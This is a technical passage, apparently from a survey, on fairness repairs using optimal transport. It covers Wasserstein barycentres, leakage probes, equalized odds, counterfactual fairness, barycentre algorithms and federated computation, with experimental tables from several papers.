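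Tang and colleagues use noise differently. Their method produces two representations of each image or text, the first trained to predict the sensitive attribute and the second trained for the task. It limits the length of the first to C, adds normal noise with standard deviation Cσ to it, and joins the two. Two vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart, so the bound above limits the total variation of the noisy part to 1/σ. The task representation receives no noise. Although training penalises its dependence on the attribute, the joined representation has no comparable guarantee.

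### From samples to new people

Repairing a sample exactly may require splitting a point between several destinations. Suppose group A has one person, at 0, and group B has two, at −1 and 1. With uniform weights, the barycentre has half its mass at −½ and half at ½, so A's member must be split between the two. A common shortcut instead moves each person to the average of their destinations. B's members then go to −½ and ½, but A's member stays at 0, so the groups remain perfectly distinguishable.

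Del Barrio and colleagues instead replace A's member with two half-weight copies, at −½ and ½, so the two groups match exactly. Weighted copies work as training data, but a decision about a real person needs a single value. Drawing one copy at random keeps the distribution right but can give people with identical data different results.

Even if two samples match perfectly, the populations they came from may not. The transport plan also specifies destinations only for people in the sample. The 2025 paper *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* extends the repair of Gordaliza and colleagues to new inputs. Any such extension has to estimate where unseen points should go, so a probe should be tested on people whose data was not used to fit the repair.

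### Information outside the repaired features

The independence argument covers only functions of X̃ alone. A recipient can sometimes recover the group by combining X̃ with other data, most clearly the original data. In the A/B example, a score of 60 becomes 55.5 in group A and 81 in group B. Anyone who sees both the original and the repaired score can work out the group, unless the original score is 30, which stays the same in both groups.

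Repairing each feature separately is not enough either, as the earlier example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 showed. An organisation therefore has to jointly repair all the features it releases, and a recipient who adds an unrepaired feature may make it possible to infer the attribute again.

Outcome labels cause a similar problem. Xu and Strohmer consider the extreme case in which the label is a multiple of the attribute, Y = kS. If X̃ is independent of S, it contains no information about Y, so a model given only X̃ predicts the same average for everyone. But a model also given S predicts kS, which reveals the group completely. They therefore consider replacing the labels with repaired labels Ỹ too. There are three possible requirements.

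| What must be independent of S | Effect |
|---|---|
| X̃ | Protects every model that uses only the repaired features |
| X̃, and the best prediction of Ỹ from X̃ and S | Also gives demographic parity for the best predictor that has access to S |
| The pair (X̃, Ỹ) | Protects anything computed from the features and labels together |

Requiring independence of X̃ alone leaves the labels unchanged and keeps the most useful information. Requiring independence of the pair is safest when the publisher doesn't know which variables others will use as features and which as labels, but it loses the most accuracy. Xu and Strohmer choose the middle option as a compromise.

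That option still permits some leakage. In the example with the reversed scale, a predictor with access to S gives x in one group and 1 − x in the other. The feature and the prediction are each uniform in both groups, so the requirement holds, but anyone who sees both values can tell the groups apart. Independence across the whole population also does not ensure independence among people with the same outcome, which matters for equalized odds.

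### Repairing features and labels together

Subject to the middle requirement, Xu and Strohmer look for the repaired data that minimise

E‖Y − E(Ỹ | X̃)‖²

Here E(Ỹ | X̃) is the best prediction a model could learn from the repaired data, and Y is the original label. A trained model's root-mean-square error is at most the square root of this quantity plus the model's own error in learning E(Ỹ | X̃). The publisher can reduce only the part due to the repair and leaves the rest to whoever trains the model.

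Their solution moves the features to their barycentre and then changes the labels so that the best predictions also follow a barycentre. The example with the reversed scale shows that this is not always optimal. But it has a practical version that needs only means and covariances. If group s has mean m_s and covariance C_s, its features move by the affine map

x → m + C_s^(−½) (C_s^½ C C_s^½)^½ C_s^(−½) (x − m_s)

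where m is the weighted average of the group means and C solves the fixed-point equation given earlier for normal distributions. This produces the affine barycentre, which Xu and Strohmer call the pseudo-barycentre. It equals the true barycentre when the groups are normal.

The same formula applies to the labels, with the covariance of each group's linear predictions in place of C_s. This step can come before training because the best prediction is an average, so the best prediction of aY + b is a times the best prediction of Y, plus b. Changing the labels therefore has the same effect as changing the predictions afterwards.

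Suppose that after the features have moved, both groups have a single feature x with a standard normal distribution. The average label at x is 50 + 10x in A and 40 + 5x in B, so the best predictions have the same distributions as the scores in the A/B example. The method changes a label y to 47 + 0.85(y − 50) in A and to 47 + 1.7(y − 40) in B. The average repaired label at x is then 47 + 8.5x in both groups, so a model trained on these data needs no group-specific correction.

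The labels themselves can still differ between groups. If the original labels vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, that becomes 8.5 in A and 17 in B. A model trained to predict the average does not capture this difference, but someone who receives the labels could use it to guess the group. Meeting the stronger requirement on the pair (X̃, Ỹ) would also mean removing it.

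Xu and Strohmer tested the method on the Adult, COMPAS, law school and US community crime datasets. For classification, they compared it with two earlier methods that repair data before training. With both logistic regression and random forests, their method brought the disparity in acceptance rates close to zero on Adult and COMPAS while keeping a relatively high AUC. This suggests that affine maps can be enough for parity in practice even when the data are not normal.

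For predictions of a single number, the affine method performed similarly to the exact barycentre method of Chzhen and colleagues. On the law school data, it did slightly better with linear regression and slightly worse with a neural network. Another test used 87 features of US communities to predict 11 housing and crime variables at once. In this test, leaving out the racial variable removed almost none of the disparity, and repairing the data before training worked about as well as repairing the predictions afterwards.

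The difference in running time was much larger. On the law school data, the affine repair took 0.8 seconds and the exact method took about 6,400. On the crime data, they took 3.7 and 78 seconds. Most of this gap probably comes from the implementation. For a single score, the exact method requires only sorting and looking up ranks, which should take well under a second for about 20,000 students. The affine repair has a more fundamental advantage when there are many features, because it avoids computing a full barycentre. It also needs to run only once, however many models people later train.

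These experiments measured disparities in predictions but did not try to predict the sensitive attribute S from the repaired data. They show that several models trained on the repaired data made fairer predictions, but not how much a determined recipient could learn about S.

### How to test for leakage

Researchers often inspect representations with t-SNE, which plots vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. They colour the points by group and look for separate clusters, as Liu and colleagues do for sex in Adult. Moslemi and colleagues also rely on such plots. Clear separation is good evidence of leakage, because t-SNE does not use the group labels, but mixed colours are weak evidence that there is no leakage. Suppose 499 coordinates have the same distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and the last coordinate is 0.01 in group A and −0.01 in group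 B. Two people are typically about 32 units apart, so the last coordinate barely affects which people are close neighbours, and the plot would mix the groups. A linear probe could still use that coordinate to separate them perfectly.

A linear probe detects differences of this kind and gives a numerical score. If it succeeds, the representation leaks sensitive information, but the groups may still differ in spread, correlation or shape when it fails, as the X-ray experiment showed. A failed linear probe is most useful when everyone who receives the representation will train only linear classifiers on it.

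Nonlinear probes can find more than linear ones. If a probe has a balanced accuracy of b on new people, the total variation is at least 2b − 1, apart from sampling error, so a probe that reaches 80% shows that the total variation is at least 0.6. But no probe's failure puts an upper limit on total variation. Suppose the software rounds the last decimal to an even digit for one group and to an odd digit for the other. An ordinary neural network is unlikely to detect the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can tell which group each person belongs to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is hard to verify, which is why researchers usually report how well a probe can predict the attribute.

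The choice of measure also affects how successful a probe appears. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs Tang and colleagues use, 77% of the images belong to the larger age group. A probe that always guesses this group has an accuracy of 77% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Scores also vary because of sampling error. A probe that guesses at random will usually score between 48% and 52% with 1,000 test images from each group, and between 43% and 57% with 100 from each.

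A convincing test therefore trains several kinds of nonlinear probe on plenty of repaired data and evaluates them on people whose data was not used to fit the repair or the probes. Protection against every possible probe requires a bound that follows from how the organisation released the data, such as the limit that added noise places on total variation.

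## Aligning groups within each outcome class

A repair that hides the group completely also removes any information about the outcome that is tied to the group. Suppose 60% of group C and 30% of group D would repay a loan, and the lender's model scores every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0. Group C makes up 95% of the applicants. Moving both groups' scores to their population-weighted barycentre leaves the top 30% of each group at 1 and the bottom 40% at 0. The middle 30%, who are repayers in C and defaulters in D, all receive 0.95. If the lender accepts everyone above ½, it now accepts 60% of each group, and half of the borrowers it accepts from D will default.

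### A lower bound on the groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost. Let π_s be the outcome rate of group s, meaning the share of its members with a positive outcome. If a yes-or-no classifier satisfies demographic parity, the groups' error rates satisfy

err_C + err_D ≥ |π_C − π_D|

To see why, let r be the acceptance rate that the two groups share. Within group s, the average of Y − Ŷ is π_s − r, and the average of |Y − Ŷ| is the error rate. An average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so err_s ≥ |π_s − r|. Adding the two groups gives

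err_C + err_D ≥ |π_C − r| + |π_D − r| ≥ |π_C − π_D|

With repayment rates of 60% and 30%, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. If the lender knows who will repay, any acceptance rate r between 30% and 60% reaches this bound, and r determines how the errors are split. Accepting 45% of each group gives both an error rate of 15%, while accepting 60% gives D an error rate of 30% and the other group none. Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If D makes up 5% of the applicants, a 30% error rate in D adds only 1.5 points to the overall error rate.

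Approximate parity weakens the bound. Zhao and Gordon show that we can subtract the gap in acceptance rates from the right-hand side. For classifiers trained on a representation, we can instead subtract the total variation between the groups' representations. An exact repair makes the total variation zero, so the full bound applies to every model that uses only the repaired data.

Actual errors can be much larger than the bound. If we read the scores in the A/B example as percentages, the outcome rates are 50% and 40%, so the bound is 10 points. The best fair classifier has error rates of about 43% in both groups, mostly because the outcomes are hard to predict.

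Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second, the adversary, to predict sex from the first network's representation. Training penalised the first network when the adversary succeeded. The table shows their results in percentage points. The lower bound is calculated from the gap in acceptance rates.

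| Weight of the penalty | Gap in acceptance rates | Lower bound on the sum of errors | Actual sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed most of the gap in acceptance rates and added only 2 points of error, because the network already made more errors than the bound requires. Raising it to 50 added another 6.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap further. Making acceptance rates more equal did not make accuracy more equal, as the difference between men's and women's error rates stayed at around 11 points throughout.

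### A barycentre for each outcome

The alternative is to compute a separate barycentre for each outcome class. Let P_{s,y} be the distribution of features among members of group s with outcome y. For each y, the target Q_y minimises

Σ p_{s|y} W₂²(P_{s,y}, Q)

where the sum runs over the groups and p_{s|y} is group s's share of the people with outcome y. Uniform weights are also possible. Each person moves to the barycentre for their own outcome, so repayers in C and D end up with one distribution and defaulters with another. Moslemi and colleagues also use a separate target for each class, although theirs is an average of group means.

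Among people with the same outcome, the repaired features are now independent of the group, and so is any function of them. Every classifier that uses only these features therefore satisfies equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any representation that is independent of the group given the outcome.

If the clusters near 20 and 80 in the earlier example are defaulters and repayers, a separate barycentre for each outcome keeps both clusters in place instead of moving some people to 38. Perfect prediction also remains possible. A perfect classifier accepts 60% of C and 30% of D, and this 30-point gap reduces Zhao and Gordon's bound to zero.

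Acceptance rates still differ under equalized odds. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the acceptance rate in group s is

FPR + π_s(TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the lender accepts 56% of C and 38% of D. The gap in acceptance rates can never exceed the gap in outcome rates, but it may still be too large to meet a legal standard. For example, the perfect classifier accepts members of D at half the rate of members of C, which violates the four-fifths rule.

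Overall error rates can differ too. If the classifier wrongly rejects 40% of repayers and wrongly accepts 10% of defaulters, it makes errors on 28% of C and 19% of D, because C has a higher proportion of repayers. Zhao and colleagues show that, under equalized odds, the groups' overall error rates are equal if the classifier wrongly rejects repayers at the same rate as it wrongly accepts defaulters.

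Their own method replaces barycentres with two adversaries, one that tries to predict group membership among people with positive outcomes and one that does so among people with negative outcomes. It also gives both outcomes equal weight when it measures prediction error. On Adult, it kept the differences in true and false positive rates small and, with the strongest penalty, almost eliminated the difference in error rates, which was about 12 points for the other methods. But the total error rose considerably, because only a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners and the method gives that quarter as much total weight as the other three quarters. On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants reoffended, it balanced accuracy and fairness best among the methods tested.

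### What the outcome still reveals

After this repair, the features of group s follow the mixture π_sQ₁ + (1 − π_s)Q₀. Subtracting one group's mixture from the other's gives (π_C − π_D)(Q₁ − Q₀), so the total variation between the groups is

|π_C − π_D| × TV(Q₁, Q₀)

If the representation reveals the outcome perfectly, TV(Q₁, Q₀) is 1 and the total variation between C and D is 0.3. The best probe then has a balanced accuracy of 65%. It assigns everyone who would repay to C and everyone else to D, which is correct for 60% of C and 70% of D. If the two barycentres overlap so that TV(Q₁, Q₀) is 0.5, the best probe's balanced accuracy is 57.5%.

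The leakage disappears only if the outcome rates are equal or Q₁ and Q₀ are the same. In the second case, the features contain no information about the outcome. Therefore, when outcome rates differ, no representation that helps predict the outcome can both hide the group completely and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier. An organisation needs a single target to keep the attribute secret, or a target for each outcome to equalize errors.

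The two aims also need different tests. Class-wise repair should make the groups identical among repayers, so in this example a probe that reaches 65% among repayers alone is evidence that the repair has failed, while one that reaches 65% on everyone is not.

### When the outcome is unknown

Class-wise repair requires knowing the outcome, which a lender is trying to predict. Suppose repayers' scores average 60 in C and 50 in D, defaulters' scores average 40 and 20, and the spread is the same in all four cases. With uniform weights, the two barycentres have means of 55 and 30. A score of 50 in C should then move to 45 if the applicant will repay and to 40 if they will default. Because the repair uses the outcome, repaired training data contain information about it that a new applicant's data lack, so a model may perform worse on applicants than its training results suggest.

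Replacing the outcome with a prediction does not solve the problem, because it makes the features independent of the group among people with the same prediction, who may have different outcomes. If the prediction identifies 90% of repayers in group C but only 60% in group D, a classifier trained on the repaired features can reproduce that gap when the prediction can be recovered from those features.

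Hardt and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting decisions instead of features. They use known outcomes to choose a cut-off for each group, or a random mixture of cut-offs, so that the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) match across groups. For new applicants, the method needs only their score and group. Suppose the lender's model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in C, but 70% and 20% in D. The lender can match D's rates by following the model for a random 71% of C's applicants, accepting 13% regardless of their scores and rejecting the other 16%. This makes decisions worse for C without improving them for D. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in shifting the burden of poor predictions to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a post-processing framework that also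 covers more than two outcome classes and models without access to the attribute.

In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) again use the single barycentre but move scores only a fraction θ of the way towards it. They choose the θ that minimises the gap in true positive rates, false positive rates or both, averaged over all cut-offs. The average gap is a convex function of θ, so this minimum is easy to compute. They report good results on two benchmark datasets.

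However, partial repair cannot always achieve equalized odds. It preserves the order of scores within each group, so it cannot make a group's scores more informative. In the A/B example, if we fully repair the scores and accept the top half of each group, the TPR and FPR are 58% and 42% in A, but 55% and 47% in B. For every θ and at any acceptance rate, A's scores separate positive from negative outcomes better than B's.

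Another approach uses the outcomes during training, when they are known. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (2022) adds a penalty based on the cost of moving the classifier's scores to scores that satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. This penalty sometimes gave a much better trade-off between equalized odds and accuracy than other transport methods did.

### Biased labels

Equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Suppose 60% of each group is qualified for a job, but past managers recorded half of D's qualified members as unqualified. The recorded rates are then 60% in C and 30% in D. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies demographic parity and makes no real errors, yet the two groups' measured error rates sum to 30 percentage points, as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires. It also appears to violate equalized odds, because its measured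 false positive rate is 0% in C and 43% in D, where 30 of every 70 people recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified. Class-wise repair would make all 70 look like C's unqualified members.

A developer who distrusts the labels can repair them together with the features, as *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* does.

Labels can also mislead when past decisions affected the outcome. If doctors treat a high-risk patient who then recovers, the recorded outcome is good, although the patient would have been at high risk without treatment. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues showing that adjustments based on such labels can do harm. They suggest grouping people by the outcome they would have had under a given decision, but nobody observes that outcome for everyone.

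### Parity within each ability level

Another option is to compare people with the same underlying ability instead of the same recorded outcome. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) does this to achieve counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's group would not change their prediction.

In the causal model, a student's ability V is independent of their group S. Ability, group and chance determine the features X, such as homework marks, and the features influence the outcome Y, a future grade. Two equally able students can therefore have different marks because of their groups. The model also assumes that X and S together determine V exactly, and that the developer knows how to calculate V from them.

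To find a student's counterfactual prediction, we calculate their ability, switch their group, and draw new features at random from members of the new group with the same ability. Counterfactual fairness requires the distribution of predictions to be the same whichever group we choose. Since the draw depends only on ability and the chosen group, this requirement is equivalent to demographic parity within each ability level.

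The most accurate predictor that meets this requirement uses a separate barycentre at each level. If η is the best unconstrained predictor and v is the person's ability, it predicts

Σ p_{s′} F⁻¹_{v,s′}(F_{v,s}(η(x, s)))

where the sum runs over all groups s′, and F_{v,s} is the cumulative distribution function of η among members of group s with ability v. This is the earlier rule of averaging by rank, applied only among equally able people.

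Because ability is independent of the group, parity at every ability level implies parity overall. The predictions therefore don't reveal group membership, whereas a class-wise repair does. But Zhao and Gordon's bound still applies to any yes-or-no decision based on these predictions.

The random draw replaces the student's own good or bad luck. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) keeps that luck fixed. It splits each affected feature into two parts, one explained by the group and other causes and the other a personal remainder, and changes only the first. The remainders should be independent of the group, but estimates of them usually are not, so the paper moves the estimates to a barycentre. The method can also leave some effects of the group in place. For example, a college may consider it unfair for sex to affect admission directly,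 but acceptable for women to have a lower admission rate because they apply to more competitive departments.

Generali Lince and colleagues use a synthetic example to show that overall parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Ability v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and ε is a random number between −½ and ½. The feature is v + ε in one group and −v + ε in the other, and the outcome almost equals the feature. A single barycentre shifts the groups by half a unit in opposite directions, which achieves overall parity but leaves a quarter of the original unfairness within ability levels. The separate barycentres remove all of it. With equally large groups, however, averaging v + ε and −v + ε gives ε, so the fair prediction depends only on chance, not on ability. A counterfactually fair prediction may therefore be a poor measure of merit.

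The root-mean-square error should be about 0.50 with a single barycentre, 0.58 with separate ones and 0.65 when predicting from ability alone. The measured errors were in nearly the same proportions, at 85, 101 and 111 times that of the unconstrained model. These multiples are large because the unconstrained predictions were almost perfect.

They also predicted the first-year grades of Black and white law students, estimating ability in two ways. The table shows each result divided by the unconstrained model's.

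| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Unfairness within ability levels | Overall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Single barycentre | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Barycentre at each level | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | Single barycentre | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
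| Neural network | Barycentre at each level | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

With the causal model's estimate, separate barycentres removed 99% of the unfairness within ability levels, compared with 91% for a single barycentre, with almost no additional loss of accuracy. With the neural network's estimate, separate barycentres removed 80% of this unfairness but left 77% of the overall disparity. This suggests that the estimated ability differed by race, contrary to the method's assumption. If it did, the method treated part of the racial difference as a difference in ability and left it in the predictions.

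### Small cells

Computing a separate barycentre for each outcome class requires enough data in every combination of group and outcome. The Adult training set contains about 9,900 women, but only 1,100 of them are high earners. Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the expected gap is 6 points for a sample of 9,900 and 18 points for a sample of 1,100.

Ability is harder to handle because it is continuous. Generali Lince and colleagues divide it into intervals and apply the barycentre method within each. Wide intervals mix people of different abilities, while narrow ones contain few people. For 10,000 people in two groups, their formula gives 15 intervals if the distribution of predictions changes moderately with ability (a Lipschitz constant of 1). A group that makes up 10% of the data would have about 67 people in each interval.

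They prove that, with high probability, the remaining unfairness is at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3) for n people. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the best fair predictor with a mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), so halving this error can take eight times as much data. The constant in the fairness guarantee is so large that, for two equally large groups and the same Lipschitz constant, the guarantee only rules out the worst possible unfairness once the sample exceeds about 2.6 million people. The method may do much better in practice, as it did on the law school data, but an organisation with a few thousand records would have to test this.

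## Estimating barycentres of many-dimensional features

Sorting a single score matches the groups by rank, and we can match a new person by finding their rank in the sorted list. A representation of 128 or 512 numbers has no such order, so an organisation has to search for the best matches and then find another way to extend them to people outside the sample. The organisation also needs far more data, because small errors in each coordinate add up over hundreds of coordinates. The affine barycentre avoids the search by using only means and covariances, but it can leave other differences between the groups.

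### Why the exact barycentre is hard to compute

With four groups of 1,000 people, there are 10¹² ways to choose one person from each group. Some barycentre uses at most 3,997 of these matches. A linear program can find them, but it has a variable for every possible match, so its size grows exponentially with the number of groups.

*Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2022) that computing a Wasserstein barycentre is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Approximation is also hard, because no fast algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the smallest weighted sum of squared distances.

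The hardness result applies when both the dimension and the number of groups can grow. In any fixed dimension, polynomial-time algorithms exist, but their running time rises exponentially with the dimension. If the number of groups is fixed, the linear program has polynomial size. With two groups, a single transport plan between them gives the barycentre in any dimension. The hardness result therefore matters most to organisations that protect many combinations of attributes. For an organisation that compares only men and women, the main difficulties are the size of the transport problem and the treatment of new people.

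### Averaging matches between pairs of groups

Li and colleagues adjust an existing model's output, which can be a representation or several predictions. For example, a college may predict how likely each applicant is to accept an offer and to complete the degree. Adjusting each prediction separately could leave the two correlated differently in each group, so Li and colleagues treat the output as one vector. They minimise the mean squared change to this vector, subject to a limit on the weighted sum of squared W₂ distances from the groups' output distributions to their barycentre.

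The method has four steps:

1. Find the best transport plan between every pair of groups. Four groups need six plans.
2. For each person in the sample, average their own output with their expected destinations in the other groups, using the groups' shares as weights. These averages form an approximate barycentre.
3. Find the best plan from each group to the approximate barycentre.
4. Give a new person a weighted average of the destinations of sample members from the same group, with most weight on those whose original outputs are similar.

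The approximate barycentre's weighted sum of squared distances is at most twice the minimum. In the earlier example, where one group has one person at 0 and the other has people at −1 and 1, the exact barycentre's sum is 0.25. The approximation puts half its mass at 0 and a quarter at each of −½ and ½, which raises the sum to 0.375. This inaccuracy makes the predictions worse but does not prevent parity.

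Step 4 is called kernel regression. It gives each sample member a weight of exp(−d²/h²), where d is the distance between that member's output and the new person's, and the bandwidth h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With h = 0.04, someone at distance 0.1 gets about 140 million times as much weight as someone at distance 0.2, so the new person in effect receives the nearest member's destination. The organisation doesn't have to train a new model, but it does have to keep the sample and know each new person's group.

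Li and colleagues tested the method on disease labels for chest X-rays in CheXpert, ten facial attributes in CelebA, and customer categories. Their graphs show that the method left less disparity than rival methods at the same accuracy on the X-rays and faces, and lost almost no accuracy on the X-rays. On the customer data, two rivals lost accuracy without reducing disparity.

Li and colleagues also repaired 128-dimensional representations of CelebA images and 512-dimensional representations of UTKFace, a set of 23,705 face images in five racial categories. Repairing one coordinate at a time left the groups clearly separate, while joint repair brought them closer together. They judged this from a distance between the groups' distributions and from t-SNE plots, and did not train a probe to test for leakage. To keep the transport problems manageable, they used only 5% of the CelebA and CheXpert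 training images, about 8,100 and 11,200 respectively, which left fewer examples of small groups.

### Moving a cloud of points

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* describes a method that avoids loading all the data at once. It starts with a cloud of random points and gradually moves them to reduce

Σ λᵢ W₂²(Pᵢ, Q) + penalties

where Q is the distribution of the cloud. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch from every group and finds a transport plan between the cloud and each batch. It then moves each point towards the weighted average of its matches. There is no neural network to train, since the algorithm adjusts only the positions of the points.

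To speed up the calculation further, the method uses blurred transport plans, which spread each point's mass over several partners. On a graphics processor, it ran 2 to 50 times as fast as an earlier algorithm by Cuturi and Doucet, which ran out of memory with more than 16,384 points.

Both shortcuts can pull the cloud inwards. If a batch contains only one member of each group, or if the blur is so strong that every point matches everyone equally, each point is drawn on average towards the weighted average of the group means. Without a penalty to keep the points apart, the cloud shrinks to that average and loses all information about individuals. Larger batches and less blur reduce the shrinkage.

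The algorithm produces a target cloud, but to repair people's data we still need a transport plan from each group to that cloud. To repair a new person's data, we also need a further rule, such as kernel regression. The paper proves that the algorithm converges if a certain condition holds, but nobody has shown that it holds for distributions in general.

### Repairing features alone or with labels

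The same paper also moves features and labels together. It measures the squared distance between two people as

‖x − x′‖² + β‖y − y′‖²

where x contains the features, y encodes the label and β sets the cost of matching different labels. A large β favours matches between people with the same outcome. But if the groups' repayment rates differ, some repayers must match defaulters. With equal weights, these matches have a label halfway between the two outcomes. One optional penalty pushes such labels towards a clear yes or no, and another pushes points with different labels apart.

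The table compares the two kinds of repair, with averages over three runs. In the first six rows, each cell gives the accuracy of a model trained on the data and the ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is 1 under parity. For the crime data, each cell gives the mean squared error and the difference between the groups' average predictions, which is 0 under weak parity.

| Dataset and attribute | No repair | Features only | Features and labels |
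|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8%, 1.96 | 79.2%, 1.01 | 79.3%, 0.99 |
| Adult, race | 80.8%, 0.61 | 79.9%, 0.99 | 83.3%, 0.98 |
| Adult, sex and race | 80.8%, 2.13 | 79.2%, 1.03 | 84.8%, 0.91 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.4%, 1.97 | 65.9%, 1.02 | 66.6%, 1.05 |
| Credit, sex | 81.2%, 0.92 | 80.2%, 1.04 | 81.3%, 1.09 |
| Law school, sex | 63.1%, 0.94 | 62.7%, 1.00 | 61.8%, 1.02 |
| Crime, race | 0.018, 0.212 | 0.037, 0.000 | 0.042, 0.004 |

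The paper concludes that joint repair performs best on average. Its mean rank among six methods, over both accuracy and disparity, was 3.1, compared with 3.6 for repairing only the features. Joint repair ranked better on accuracy (3.6 against 5.6), but repairing only the features ranked better on disparity (1.7 against 2.7) and came closer to parity in six of the seven rows. On Credit, a dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients, joint repair left the ratio slightly further from 1 than no repair.

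Joint repair raised accuracy on Adult from 80.8% to as much as 84.8%. This is a real improvement only if accuracy was measured against the original labels, because a repair that separates the classes can make its own labels easier to predict. The difference of 0.000 on the crime data is surprisingly small. Chance alone should leave a visible difference between two groups of new communities, but the difference would be zero if both groups had moved to exactly the same points.

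### Learning a flow that moves new people

Montesuma trains a neural network that can move people outside the sample without kernel regression. The network takes a person's features, their group and the barycentre's weights as input. One part estimates how to match each group to the barycentre. The other predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point should move at each time t between 0 and 1.

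In each round of training, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose random weights and draw a batch from each group.
2. Average randomly matched points to get a rough barycentre, then move each of its points to the weighted average of the group members that the network matches to it.
3. Use these matches to improve the matching part of the network.
4. Choose a person z₀, a matching point z₁ of the barycentre and a random time t. Train the velocity part to predict z₁ − z₀ from the position (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁.

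Flow matching trains a network to predict velocity by minimising the mean squared error. To repair a new person's data, we start from their features and take 100 small steps, each in the predicted direction. Because training covers many choices of weights, an organisation can switch between population and uniform weights without retraining.

Montesuma compared the method with the gradient flow and with Cuturi and Doucet's algorithm, repairing only the features and then training a logistic regression on the repaired data. Each cell again gives accuracy and the ratio of positive prediction rates.

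| Dataset and attribute | No repair | Cuturi and Doucet | Gradient flow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8%, 0.51 | 78.8%, 1.02 | 78.7%, 1.03 | 79.7%, 1.01 |
| COMPAS, race | 69.2%, 0.66 | 67.0%, 1.01 | 65.9%, 0.98 | 67.6%, 1.02 |
| Credit, sex | 80.8%, 0.97 | 80.0%, 1.00 | 77.0%, 0.99 | 80.8%, 0.99 |
| NLSY, sex and race | 83.7%, 0.84 | 81.3%, 0.96 | 81.0%, 1.00 | 82.4%, 1.00 |

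Flow matching was the most accurate of the three repairs on every dataset, with a ratio close to 1. The gradient flow did badly on Credit, where its accuracy was 77.0%. Predicting that nobody defaults would have been more accurate, since about 78% of the clients did not default.

The averages make flow matching look more dependable than it was. On Adult, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.17 between runs, compared with 0.01 for Cuturi and Doucet's algorithm, so an organisation that trains the network once could get a ratio far from parity. For NLSY, the ratio is an average over three groups, each compared with a fourth, so a high ratio for one group can offset a low ratio for another. Montesuma also chose the reported version after comparing several on these datasets, which probably makes the results slightly optimistic.

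Other solvers sometimes failed to improve fairness. One neural-network method made it worse, lowering the ratio from 0.51 to 0.36 on Adult and from 0.84 to 0.75 on NLSY. In the gradient-flow paper's experiment on crime data, two neural methods reduced the difference in average predictions only from 0.212 to 0.211 and 0.205. A solver that does not reach the common target may leave the groups as different as before, or make them more different.

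Both papers also test their solvers on stretched copies of a spiral-shaped distribution, using a formula to calculate the reference barycentre. The formula relies on the claim about such families that Aldrigo disproved, so the reference may be inaccurate. The fairness experiments don't depend on this formula, but they measure only the predictions of a model trained on the repaired data and don't include a probe for the sensitive attribute.

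### Computing a barycentre without pooling records

Privacy rules may prevent organisations from combining their records. *Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (Lin and Ruszczyński, 2025) proposes an algorithm in which each data holder keeps its own records and exchanges summaries with a coordinator. The coordinator publishes a large set of candidate points and tries to choose a fixed number of them as the barycentre.

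The process resembles an auction. Each record has a private score, and its bid for a candidate is this score minus the weighted squared distance between them. For every candidate, each data holder reports the highest bid among its records minus their average score. The coordinator adds up the reports for each candidate and selects the candidates whose totals exceed a threshold, which it raises if it has selected too many. Each holder then assigns every selected candidate to whichever of its records bid highest. Before the next round, it raises the scores of records that received too few candidates and lowers the scores of those that received too many.

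No round requires anyone to solve a transport problem. In a test with five two-dimensional normal distributions and 1,000 candidates, the federated algorithm took 24 seconds and reached an objective value of 4.44. A standard algorithm with access to all the data reached 4.40 in 115 seconds, or 4.59 in 19 seconds with more blur. But the federated algorithm needed 2,204 rounds, so each holder would have to send about 2.2 million numbers.

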